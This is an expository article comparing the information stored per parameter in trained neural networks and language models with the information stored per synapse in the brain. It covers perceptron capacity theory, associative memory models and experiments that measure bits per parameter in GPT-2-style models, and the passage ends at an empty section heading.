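# Information stored per parameter in trained networks and per synapse in the brain

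## What a bit-width, a distinguishable strength and a stored bit are

An artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists of a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. Training gradually changes the parameters until the network predicts its training text well, and their final values contain what the network has learned. In a brain, neurons act on one another through junctions called synapses, whose strengths can change with experience. Neuroscientists have long looked for memory mainly in those strengths. Researchers have estimated how much information one parameter holds and how much one synapse holds.

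"Bit" has a different meaning in each of the following three figures. Computers usually hold each parameter of a language model in 16 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of undisclosed models from the facts they recall, gives a range of two to four bits per parameter for what a trained model can store. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) gives 4.7 bits per synapse in the rat hippocampus, a region that takes part in forming new memories. The last two figures seem to suggest that a synapse holds more information than a parameter. That may be true, but the comparison is unclear until the different meanings of "bit" are separated.

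### How many synapses there are

A network's designers choose how many parameters it has, but the number of synapses in the brain has to be estimated. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, based on roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The tenfold range reflects real uncertainty, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

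*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average count of 164 trillion (1.64 × 10^14) synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, across five young male brains. The researchers also tested whether a delay before preservation distorts such counts by keeping the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs under mortuary-like conditions for two days. Synapse density fell by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates 180 to 320 trillion synapses for the whole human brain. Both figures are towards the low end of the usual range, so a couple of hundred trillion seems a better estimate than a thousand trillion.

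### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures information by the uncertainty it removes. The uncertainty about a quantity W is its entropy:

$$H(W) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(w)}$$

Here p(w) is the probability that W has the value w, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A variable with 16 equally likely values has an entropy of four bits, because four well-chosen yes-or-no questions always identify the value. If some values are more likely than others, the entropy is lower.

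Entropy concerns one thing at a time. Storage concerns two, the data and whatever the data have left a mark on, and for that the right measure is mutual information:

$$I(D;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid D)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about W that remains once the data D is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much W reveals about D. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this quantity to define what a model has memorized. Here, "stored information" means the same quantity, the mutual information between what a network learned and its state after learning.

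Suppose a weight, meaning either a parameter or the strength of a synapse, has 16 possible levels. The data determine its level, and all 16 are equally likely before the data are known. If learning sets the weight exactly, anyone who knows the data knows the level with certainty, so the weight stores the full four bits.

Now suppose noise leaves the weight at the level learning set half the time, moves it up one level a quarter of the time, and moves it down one level a quarter of the time. (The top and bottom levels count as neighbours, to keep the sum simple.) Someone who knows the data knows the intended level, but their uncertainty about the actual level is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The weight therefore stores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits.

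Finally, suppose learning never changed the weight, so it is still at its random initial level. Knowing the data then removes none of the four bits of uncertainty about the weight, so the weight stores no information about the data.

These cases differ only in how the weights relate to the data. In each case, the weights use the 16 levels equally often, so the entropy is four bits. Someone who inspected many such weights without seeing the data could not tell the cases apart.

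### Three quantities that share a unit

The *bit-width* of a number format is how many binary digits the computer uses to hold or multiply a number. Sixteen digits allow 65,536 different patterns. An engineer picks the format, usually for speed, memory and numerical stability, and the choice does not indicate what training will store there. A synapse has no bit-width because nobody designed a number format for it.

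The number of *distinguishable strengths* is the number of levels that an observer can tell apart despite noise, and its base-2 logarithm gives the equivalent in bits. Bartol and colleagues estimated 26 distinguishable strengths, which is about 4.7 bits. The count is higher if the observer tolerates more confusion between levels. In the noisy example above, an observer who insists on never mistaking one level for another can use only every third level, which leaves five levels, or 2.3 bits.

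*Stored information* is the mutual information just defined. Unlike a bit-width or a distinguishable strength, it requires something that the network learned.

For a single weight with cleanly separate levels, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

$$I(D;W) \;\le\; H(W) \;\le\; \log_2(\text{number of levels}) \;\le\; \text{bit-width}$$

A format with b binary digits has only 2^b patterns, so it can represent at most 2^b levels. A model with 8-bit parameters therefore cannot store more than eight bits in each, a limit that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) call trivial in *Physics of Language Models*. The entropy reaches the logarithm of the number of levels only if all levels are equally common, which they seldom are in practice. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted synapses from the rat hippocampus into 24 sizes,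 which could carry at most 4.59 bits, and found an entropy of 4.1 bits because some sizes were more common than others. Stored information cannot exceed entropy, because the data cannot account for more uncertainty than there is.

When levels overlap, the middle of this chain holds only approximately. The strict observer counts 2.3 bits in the noisy weight, slightly fewer than the 2.5 it stores, and a lenient observer can count too many. Samavat and colleagues are still right that there can be no stored information without precision. But precision doesn't guarantee stored information, since the untouched weight has distinguishable levels but stores no information.

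The gap between bit-width and stored bits can be very wide for digital parameters. When Morris and colleagues trained the same networks in 32 bits instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. A computer reads back all 65,536 patterns of a 16-bit parameter without error, so hardware noise does not explain the gap. A likelier reason is that training starts from random numbers and many settings of the last few digits give practically the same outputs, so much of a parameter's bit pattern has little to do with the data.

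A synapse can also have more distinguishable strengths without storing much more information. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses model synapses that have a limited number of states and must keep learning new patterns, which weakens the memory of old ones. With few synapses and the best possible learning rule, the information stored per synapse barely depends on the number of states. The analysis covered up to about eight states, and going from two to eight raises the base-2 logarithm of the number of states from one bit to three.

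### Why "per parameter" is an average

The example so far has had one weight, but real networks do not store things one weight at a time. Suppose a network stores the result of one coin toss in two two-level weights. It sets the first at random, then sets the second to match the first for heads and to differ from it for tails. Neither weight alone holds any information about the toss, but the two together determine it, so the network stores one bit, an average of half a bit per weight. If both weights instead simply record the toss, each holds one bit when examined alone, but the pair still holds only one bit, and the average is again half a bit.

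Researchers therefore calculate the total for the whole network first, then divide it by the number of parameters or synapses. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, divide a language model's 220 million stored bits by its 100 million parameters to get 2.2 bits per parameter. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines the capacity per synapse as the mutual information between all the original patterns and all the recalled ones, divided by the number of synapses.

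Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing patterns*, object that the division oversimplifies because it treats every connection as equally useful. They studied a network in which the strength of each connection is a sum over all the stored patterns, with each pattern adding the product of the activities of the two neurons that the connection joins. Each connection therefore carries a little information about every pattern, and less about each one as more patterns are stored. A group of connections held more information about a pattern than its members held individually in total, and this information grew roughly as the number of connections to the power 1.1. The result rests on approximate formulas and groups of at most 19 connections, and Fan and Mysore expect the effect to level off in larger groups. Still, it is a good reason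 not to read 3.6 or 4.7 bits per connection as the amount that each connection holds on its own.

Information per synapse also depends on which synapses are counted. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a small model network with 49 synapses, 21 of which remain silent after learning. Removing the silent synapses does not change what the network can do, but it raises the information per synapse by three quarters, because the same total is divided by 28 instead of 49.

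### Capacity and present content

A network's capacity is the most information it can store under a given learning procedure, regardless of how much it currently stores. Morris and colleagues define it as the largest mutual information that any distribution of training data can produce. To estimate it, they trained networks on larger and larger sets of random data until the amount stored reached a plateau. Networks trained on small sets memorized everything and could have stored more, so their content per parameter was well below their capacity per parameter. Even the plateau is a lower bound on capacity, because the usual training method isn't guaranteed to find the best parameter settings.

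No one can run this experiment on a brain, because it would require filling the brain with random data until it could store no more. Researchers can instead get evidence about a brain's capacity by measuring the range of strengths its synapses show, or about its content by testing what a person remembers.

Memory tests measure retrievable information, which is the part of the stored information that a network's outputs or a person's behaviour reveal. It can be less than the stored total but never more because, as Fan and Mysore explain, data pass first into the connections and then into recall. By a basic theorem of information theory, a later step in such a sequence can lose information about the data but cannot add any. The figures for language models come from outputs, so they too are lower bounds on what the parameters store.

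### Where the question comes from

These distinctions matter in estimating how large a computer would match a brain. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, arrive at each one (0.1 to 1 per second), and then by the number of arithmetic operations each arriving spike requires. In the simplest model, each arriving spike requires one addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 additions per second.

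The additions also need a precision, which Carlsmith bases on the number of distinguishable synaptic strengths and neuron voltages. The estimates Carlsmith collects range from a quarter of a bit to five bits for a synapse, and are six or seven bits for a neuron's voltage. Ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic is much more precise than any of these, and Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be enough. The same question of precision arises for memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich in which the synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have the space, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

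Expressing the answer as a number of parameters also requires a rate for converting synapses into parameters. Dividing a synapse's bits by the 16 bits of the number format gives four to eight times fewer parameters per synapse than dividing them by the two to four bits that a parameter stores. Do the bits reported for parameters and for synapses measure the same thing? Should the conversion use stored information or the bit-width of the arithmetic?

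## What theory allows a single connection to store

Exact limits on how much each adjustable connection can store are known for some simple networks. The oldest of these limits is for the perceptron, a model of a single neuron with N inputs and N weights. The perceptron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative.

One test of a network's storage uses p random input patterns, with a fair coin toss choosing the correct answer for each. If some set of weights gives every answer correctly, those weights store p bits, because anyone who has them can feed in the patterns and read back all p tosses. The patterns do not count towards the total, because the reader has to supply them.

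A perceptron with N weights can learn random binary labels for at most about 2N random patterns. Each label is one bit, so the perceptron stores about two bits per weight, even if each weight is a real number with unlimited digits.

### Counting the possible answers

Thomas Cover proved this limit in 1965 by counting labellings. There are 2^p ways to label p patterns yes or no, and C(p, N) is the number of these that some choice of N weights produces.

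With two weights, doubling both doesn't change any answer, so only their direction matters, and a direction is a point on a circle. Each pattern divides the circle into a half where the answer is yes and a half where it is no, with two boundary points between them. So p patterns make 2p boundary points, which divide the circle into 2p arcs. Each arc corresponds to one distinct set of answers, so C(p, 2) = 2p.

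For more weights, Cover added the patterns one at a time. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, a 2019 paper that extends the method, sets out the step. Take any labelling of the first p patterns that the perceptron can produce, and add a new pattern. Sometimes the weights can turn, without changing the old answers, until the sum for the new pattern is exactly zero. A tiny further turn one way then gives yes and the other way gives no, so the old labelling becomes two new ones. Otherwise the old answers already fix the new one, and the old labelling becomes just one. Requiring a sum of exactly zero removes one dimension from the choice of weights, so C(p, N − 1) labellings split in two. Hence

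$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1), \qquad C(p,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

| Patterns | All labellings | Produced by 2 weights | Produced by 3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 32 |

N weights can produce exactly half of the labellings of p = 2N patterns, so two weights produce half of the labellings of four patterns, and three weights produce half of the labellings of six. This is because the sum at p = 2N covers half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients. The formula requires the patterns to be in "general position", meaning that no N of them lie in a common plane through the origin (or its equivalent in other dimensions). Random patterns almost always satisfy this.

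The review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) justifies setting the limit at half by noting that the fraction drops sharply from one to zero when N is large. By Cover's formula, 100 weights can produce nearly every labelling of 150 patterns but fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 250. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) includes a proof that when the number of patterns exceeds 2N by any fixed percentage, the fraction shrinks exponentially as N grows.

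The limit of two bits per weight applies to arbitrary data, where the perceptron must reproduce whatever labels the coin gives. Data that happen to suit the network can exceed it. The number of labellings the perceptron can produce keeps growing after 2N patterns, though more slowly than the number of all labellings. For 4N patterns it is roughly 2^(3.2N), so someone free to choose among those labellings could store 3.2 bits per weight.

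### Noise and fixed signs

Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 with a different method. She calculated the fraction of all weight settings that get every pattern right and found the load at which the typical fraction falls to zero. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) notes that her result agrees with Cover's geometric argument.

Gardner's method can also handle a perceptron that has to withstand noise. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains the idea: the sum must clear zero by a margin κ, so that small errors in the input do not flip the answer. If κ is measured in units of the typical size of the sum for an unrelated pattern, the number of patterns per weight is

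$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\,dt\right]^{-1}$$

The capacity is 2 with no margin and about 0.52 with a margin of one unit, so a fairly modest demand for reliability reduces it by about three quarters.

A biological synapse can become stronger or weaker, but an excitatory synapse does not normally become inhibitory, so the sign of its weight is fixed. Fixing the sign of one weight confines the weights to one side of a plane, as storing a pattern does. Fixing all N signs therefore uses as much capacity as storing N patterns. If inputs are positive and negative equally often, Cover's count leaves capacity for only N real patterns, or one bit per weight.

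### Weights with only two values

Suppose each weight can be only +1 or −1. There are then 2^N settings, which cannot store more than N bits.

A rough count suggests that the perceptron might reach this limit. Each random pattern rules out half the settings on average. Ten weights have 1,024 settings, of which about 512 survive the first pattern and 256 the second, and after ten patterns one is left on average. But the average is misleading. A few lucky sets of patterns leave a great many survivors and pull the average up, while a typical set leaves far fewer. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, gives this as the reason why the simple count puts the limit at N patterns when the true limit is lower. ("Ising perceptron" is the physicists' name for a perceptron with two-valued weights.)

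Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted in 1989 that the true limit is about 0.833 patterns per weight. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives the right answer but does not prove it, and a proof took more than three decades. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) recounts that for a long time mathematicians could show only that the limit lay above zero and below one by unspecified amounts.

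Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the limit is at least the predicted value, and Huang proved that it is no higher. Both proofs assumed that certain explicit functions never rise above zero, which ordinary computer calculations supported but did not establish. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified these conditions with interval arithmetic, which strictly bounds every rounding error. This completed the proof and placed the limit between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

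Going from one-bit weights to weights of unlimited precision raises a perceptron's storage only from 0.833 to 2 bits per weight, a factor of 2.4. The 2-bit limit also applies to 16-bit weights, since their values are real numbers. On this task, a perceptron would therefore leave most of a 16-bit format unused even if training found the best possible weights.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Cover, Gardner, and Krauth and Mézard all asked only whether they exist. For two-valued weights, Gong and Li proved that a typical working setting is isolated, meaning that changing any small number of weights, up to a fixed fraction of the total, breaks at least one stored answer. A procedure that flips a few weights at a time therefore cannot move from one typical solution to another without making mistakes on the way. Denser groups of solutions are exponentially rare. Extra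 digits in each weight may help during learning because they allow small steps, even if they add little to what the finished network stores.

### What simple learning rules achieve

The limits above allow any choice of weights. A synapse probably has to change on the basis of what it can detect locally, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. For networks with local rules, the storage per connection comes from one formula:

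$$\text{bits per connection} = \frac{\text{patterns stored} \times \text{bits per pattern}}{\text{number of connections}}$$

John Hopfield's 1982 network connects each of N units to all the others. A pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every unit, so a random pattern contains N bits. As in Fan and Mysore's network, each connection's strength is a sum of products, one for each pattern. Starting from a damaged version of a pattern, the units repeatedly update one another until they settle close to the original. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, gives the capacity as about 0.14N random patterns. With about N² connections, that is 0.14N × N / N² = 0.14 bits per connection. This figure is slightly too high because the recalled patterns contain a few errors. The rule gives the connections from A to B and from B to A the same strength, so counting each pair once doubles the figure to 0.28 bits.

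The local rule lets the network hold about 0.14N patterns, while the best possible weights would let it hold about 2N. The higher figure comes from treating each unit as a perceptron, because it has to produce its own value from the values of all the others to hold a pattern steady. The choice of learning rule therefore changes storage by a factor of 14, far more than the factor of 2.4 between the crudest weights and perfectly precise ones.

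Hopfield's network also shows how little the spread of strengths can reveal about storage. With 1,000 units and 140 patterns, the network has about 500,000 distinct connections and the patterns contain only 140,000 bits in total, so the network cannot store more than 0.28 bits per connection. Yet each strength is a sum of 140 terms, each +1 or −1, and the resulting distribution has an entropy of about 4.6 bits, which could be mistaken for the amount each connection stores. The figures differ because the strengths, though precise, noise-free and completely determined by the data, repeat much of the same information in different combinations.

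David Willshaw and colleagues described a more efficient network in 1969. Each synapse is either off or on, and all are off at first. The network learns to associate an input pattern with an output pattern by switching on every synapse that joins an active input to an active output. When given the input pattern again, it recalls the output by activating the output neurons that receive a signal from every active input.

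Synapses can store more information when each pattern has very few active neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 input neurons and 1,000 output neurons, and each pattern activates ten of them. Each association then switches on at most 100 of the million synapses, so about half the synapses are on after 6,900 associations. An output neuron that should stay silent is activated by mistake only if its synapses from all ten active inputs are on, which has a probability of about one in 1,000. Each recall therefore includes about one wrong neuron. Specifying which ten of the 1,000 output neurons are active takes about 78 bits, so the network stores 6,900 × 78 / 1,000,000, or about 0.54 bits per synapse, before any deduction for the errors.

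Larger networks come closer to a limit of ln 2, or 0.69 bits per synapse. If each side has n neurons and each pattern activates k of them, half the synapses are on after the network stores (n²/k²) ln 2 associations. Keeping errors to about one per recall requires k = log₂ n. When n is very large, each output pattern then contains roughly k log₂ n = k² bits. Multiplying this by the number of associations and dividing by the n² synapses gives ln 2 bits per synapse.

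This figure of 0.69 bits is not directly comparable with every other figure per synapse. Barrett and van Rossum point out in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that it measures the total content of the outputs at the load where one error is expected. They counted information differently and gave Willshaw's synapses another task, in which a neuron only has to recognize whether it has seen a pattern before, and found at most 0.11 bits per synapse.

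### When new memories overwrite old ones

A Hopfield or Willshaw network learns a fixed set of patterns and then stops. If it keeps learning, all its memories degrade together until none is usable. A brain has to keep learning, and its synapses cannot grow without limit. When synaptic strengths have upper and lower limits, each new memory partly erases the older ones, so the network remembers recent patterns and forgets old ones.

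A simple case shows how much this costs. Suppose a neuron has n two-valued synapses, and each new pattern resets every synapse with probability f to the value that suits it. Right after learning, about fn synapses carry a trace of the pattern, against random variation of about √n from the rest. After t more patterns, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx f\sqrt{n}\,(1-f)^t$$

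A large f makes a memory strong at first, but it disappears almost at once, while a very small f makes a memory last but leaves it too weak to detect. The best compromise is to set f to a few times 1/√n, which keeps a memory above the noise for about √n/e further patterns, where e is about 2.72. For 10,000 synapses, that is about 37 patterns. Quadrupling the number of synapses only doubles the number of patterns remembered, so the information per synapse falls.

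Barrett and van Rossum worked out the best learning rules for this kind of synapse. Their model neuron receives an endless series of patterns and must tell old ones from new ones. Each old pattern contributes up to one bit, depending on how reliably the neuron recognizes it. They divided the total by the number of synapses.

With few synapses, the total information stored is small and grows in proportion to their number. For patterns in which half the inputs are active, the best rule for two-valued synapses changes every synapse at every step, keeping only the latest pattern, and stores 0.115 bits per synapse. Continuous, unbounded synapses, which never have to overwrite anything, reach about 0.11 bits per synapse on the same recognition task, so unlimited precision brings no gain when there are few synapses.

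With many synapses, recent patterns are already stored at close to the maximum of one bit each, so it is wasteful for every synapse to learn every pattern. The information per synapse then falls as 1/√n, consistent with the simple calculation above. More strengths do help here, because finer steps let the synapses change more gradually. Storage at first rises in proportion to the number of strengths and then levels off.

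A real neuron's regime depends largely on how sparse its activity is. For two-valued synapses and patterns that activate one input in 200, the regime changes at roughly 10,000 synapses, about the number on a neuron in the hippocampus. Barrett and van Rossum suggest that the number of synapses per neuron may be limited for this reason, although they acknowledge that no one has accurate biological figures for the sparseness or the number of synaptic states.

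### Synapses with hidden states

In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott published the cascade model as a way around the conflict between learning quickly and remembering for a long time. In the model, a synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has several hidden states, some easier to change than others. Repeated learning in the same direction moves the synapse into a more resistant state without altering its strength. A population of synapses can therefore learn quickly with its flexible synapses and keep older memories in its resistant ones.

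The gain depends on how storage is measured. When Barrett and van Rossum optimized a cascade synapse with six states, it stored more information than a two-state synapse, except with few synapses, where the two were equal. But with many synapses, it stored less than a synapse that used its six states as six different strengths. So at least for small numbers of states, distinct strengths score higher on the information measure than hidden states do. The measure also scores many faint memories the same as a few clear ones if the total information is equal, which may not suit an animal that has to act on what it remembers.

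In 2008, Barrett and van Rossum knew of no model with bounded synapses in which total storage grew faster than the square root of the number of synapses. Marcus Benna and Fusi described one in 2016. Each of their synapses has several internal variables, linked in a chain from fast to slow. A new memory first changes the fastest variable, then gradually moves into the slower ones, where later learning disturbs it less. The number of memories the model can store grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

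If real synapses work this way, their strength is only part of their state. Two synapses of the same size could differ in how easily they change, and that difference could contain information about the past that a measurement of size would miss. The benefit in the model also doesn't come from a single strength alone, since each modeled synapse is a small system of several adjustable quantities.

### Information in which connections exist

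Everything so far assumes fixed wiring. Brains also form and remove synapses, and the pattern of connections can itself hold information. Knoblauch and colleagues model this with *potential synapses*, places where two neurons come close enough for a synapse to grow.

The possible gain is easy to calculate. If a fraction c of the potential places has a synapse, the arrangement has an entropy of at most

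$$\frac{1}{c}\left[c\log_2\frac{1}{c} + (1-c)\log_2\frac{1}{1-c}\right]$$

bits per existing synapse. With a synapse in one place out of four, this is 3.2 bits. With one in a hundred, it is 8.1 bits. These synapses could all have exactly the same strength. The figures are upper limits, and a network would recall less, but they show that information per synapse has no fixed ceiling of one bit even when each synapse is simply present or absent.

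As with the removal of silent synapses, part of the effect comes from not counting the empty places, although they contain information too. In an artificial network, a parameter that training sets to zero usually still counts as a parameter. The arrangement of synapses never holds more than one bit for each place where a synapse could form.

A network also has to find the right places for its synapses. In the model of Knoblauch and colleagues, new synapses grow at random, because a synapse that does not exist yet cannot receive a signal to form. As the network replays its memories, the synapses that the memories need become stable, while the others disappear and new ones grow elsewhere. Each round increases the fraction of needed connections that exist, which Knoblauch and colleagues call *effectual connectivity*.

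This slow search reproduces some features of human memory. In one simulation, four separate five-step rehearsals left more of the needed connections in place and led to fewer recall errors than one 20-step rehearsal. People likewise tend to remember better when they spread out their study. The resemblance makes the model more plausible but doesn't measure how much information the brain's wiring holds.

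### From single connections to whole networks

Hopfield's network stores far less than the sum of the information its individual connection strengths seem to contain. Fan and Mysore found that groups of up to 19 connections held more information about a pattern than their members held separately. The two results are compatible because Fan and Mysore measured information about one pattern at a time, with all the other patterns acting as noise. A group can hold more information about that pattern because its members combine different parts of it.

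Fan and Mysore extended the trend to a whole network and estimated that the number of patterns stored in its connections should grow as the number of neurons to the power 1.2, slightly faster than the number the network can recall. They attribute the difference to information lost during recall. That is possible in principle, but going from 19 connections to a whole network is a large extrapolation.

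In the Hopfield network with 1,000 units and 140 patterns, each connection holds about 0.005 bits about any one pattern. Over half a million connections, this adds up to about 2,600 bits, but the pattern contains only 1,000. The connections in the full network must therefore hold much of the same information, whether or not those in small groups do. Fan and Mysore used continuous patterns, to which this exact calculation does not apply.

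Random patterns are hard to store, and few real data resemble them. Faces, sentences and places have regularities that a network can learn once and use many times. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* notes that a perceptron can learn more patterns when they are correlated, though the number still grows in proportion to its number of inputs. The perceptron does not necessarily store more bits as a result, because each correlated pattern contains less new information. A language model also has many layers, selects from thousands of possible next words rather than between yes and no, and adjusts all its weights together. Researchers have measured capacities in such models close to the perceptron's two bits per weight, but Cover's argument does not explain the agreement because it applies only to a single layer.

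## Language models trained on data of known information content

No theorem gives the storage capacity of a trained language model, so researchers measure it. Most generate random data, so they know exactly how much information the data contain. They then train a network on the data until it stops learning more, and calculate how much of the information it still lacks.

The calculation uses the network's predictions. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A compression program that uses these probabilities needs about log₂(1/p) bits to record a token to which the model gave probability p. Suppose each token is a random choice from 2,048. Recording it takes 11 bits without the model, or with a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2,048. If the model instead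 gives the correct token a probability of one half, recording it takes one bit, so the model has supplied the other ten.

For a dataset D made up of items x₁, x₂ and so on, and a network with P parameters whose trained values are W, the result is

$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{H(D) - \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_W(x_i)}}{P}$$

On average, the top line cannot exceed the stored information, I(D;W) = H(D) − H(D|W), where H(D|W) is the shortest average length to which anyone with the weights could compress the data. The model's predictions provide one way to compress the data, but another method of using the weights might compress it further.

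Independent random tokens have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode them in fewer bits than their entropy, the whole saving must come from memory. Real text would not work as well, because nobody knows its entropy and because a model can predict some of it without having stored it. For example, a model that has learned to add can answer a sum that was never in its training data.

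### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li applied the method to facts. They invented up to 20 million people and chose each person's attributes independently and at random:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
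| Total | | 47.59 |

Each biography also gives the city where the person works, but this follows from the employer and adds no information.

The name adds another 7.3 bits per person. Picking one of 160 million possible names takes 27.3 bits. But the biographies come in random order, so even a model that has perfectly learned the list of a million names cannot predict whose biography comes next. Specifying which of the million names comes next still takes 19.9 bits. The difference is what the model has learned per name. This brings the total to about 54.9 bits per person, or 54.9 million bits for a million people. Storing them at two bits per parameter takes about 27 million parameters.

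A program turned these attributes into English sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on the sentences from scratch. They then added up the model's remaining uncertainty over the names and attribute values only. Learning that people receive "mentorship and guidance" at university doesn't count, and neither does learning the list of 300 universities. A partly learned fact counts in part. If the model gives the right employer a probability of one quarter, it still lacks two of the eight bits, so the fact counts as six bits.

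Most of the networks used a slightly modified design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They had between one million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets in the main experiment described between 10,000 and 10 million people. At every scale the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks that needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter to hold their whole dataset learned it almost perfectly. The best networks also stored at least 2 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the biographies with lists of random identifiers and varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the size of the vocabulary.

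Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe is more than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. They estimate that these sources total at most 20.5 billion words, so they are assuming less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which is a guess about how much of the text is factual. Storing this knowledge would not necessarily enable the model to recite the text.

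### How often a model has to meet a fact

Storing two bits per parameter requires 1,000 *exposures* to each fact. An exposure is one appearance of the fact during training, in any wording. Each attribute has 50 sentence templates and the sentences can appear in any order, so each person has about 11 trillion possible biographies, and 1,000 exposures hardly ever repeat the same text. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li found a peak of about one bit per parameter.

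The last part of a network's capacity is the slowest to fill. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small networks took to learn random labels. The time rose exponentially with the fraction of the network's estimated capacity needed to store the labels. By their fitted formula, labels that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes through the data to learn, and labels that fill half take about 3,100. This helps explain why larger models memorize a given text faster, because the text takes up a smaller fraction of their capacity.

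Memorization does not always require 1,000 exposures. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), training a model to memorize random sequences reduces the number of exposures it needs to memorize new ones, and large models can learn to memorize a sequence after seeing it once.

Architecture mostly affects how fast a network learns. The LLaMA and Mistral designs, which many open models use, matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures, but at 100 exposures GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed all the feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time and which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. At 1,000 exposures, removing them did not change capacity per parameter, so the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, can store facts too. At 100 exposures, removing them cut capacity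 by more than a third.

They also tested a *mixture-of-experts* network, which splits each feed-forward layer into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Theirs had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Counting all its parameters, its capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary network's.

Poor training data reduced capacity far more. In one experiment, only an eighth of the tokens described the people whose facts Allen-Zhu and Li later tested. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. With 100 exposures to the tested facts, the capacity for those facts fell 20-fold. With 1,000 exposures, it was roughly 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with two for clean data. The network learned almost nothing about the other people, so their facts probably did not fill the available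 space, but they seem to have slowed the learning of everything else.

Two variations support this. When the filler repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce capacity. When a special token marked the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address, such as Wikipedia's, at the top of a page, which could help a model learn which sources are worth memorizing.

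### Random sequences

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on random tokens instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 options, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The networks had about 80,000 to seven million parameters and trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step. Morris and colleagues defined a network's capacity as the largest amount of information it stored across all dataset sizes.

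The largest network in the paper's table of capacities has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, the information content of 35,700 sequences. This is about 3.65 bits per parameter. Across all the networks, a straight line fitted to capacity against size has a slope of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICML conference, repeats this figure.

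Capacity per parameter depends somewhat on the network's shape. With 16-bit parameters, individual results ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. In single-layer networks, capacity per parameter fell from 3.93 to 2.88 bits as the layer became wider, while in eight-layer networks it rose with width from 2.86 to 3.65 bits. So 3.6 is a good summary, though individual networks differ from it by up to a fifth.

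The figure did predict new results well. Morris and colleagues fixed the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. They assumed that the network stores everything until it reaches its capacity and nothing after that, and this predicted the total stored with an average error of 1.7%. The error was similar when they changed the vocabulary from 128 tokens to 4,096.

### Memorization and generalization on real text

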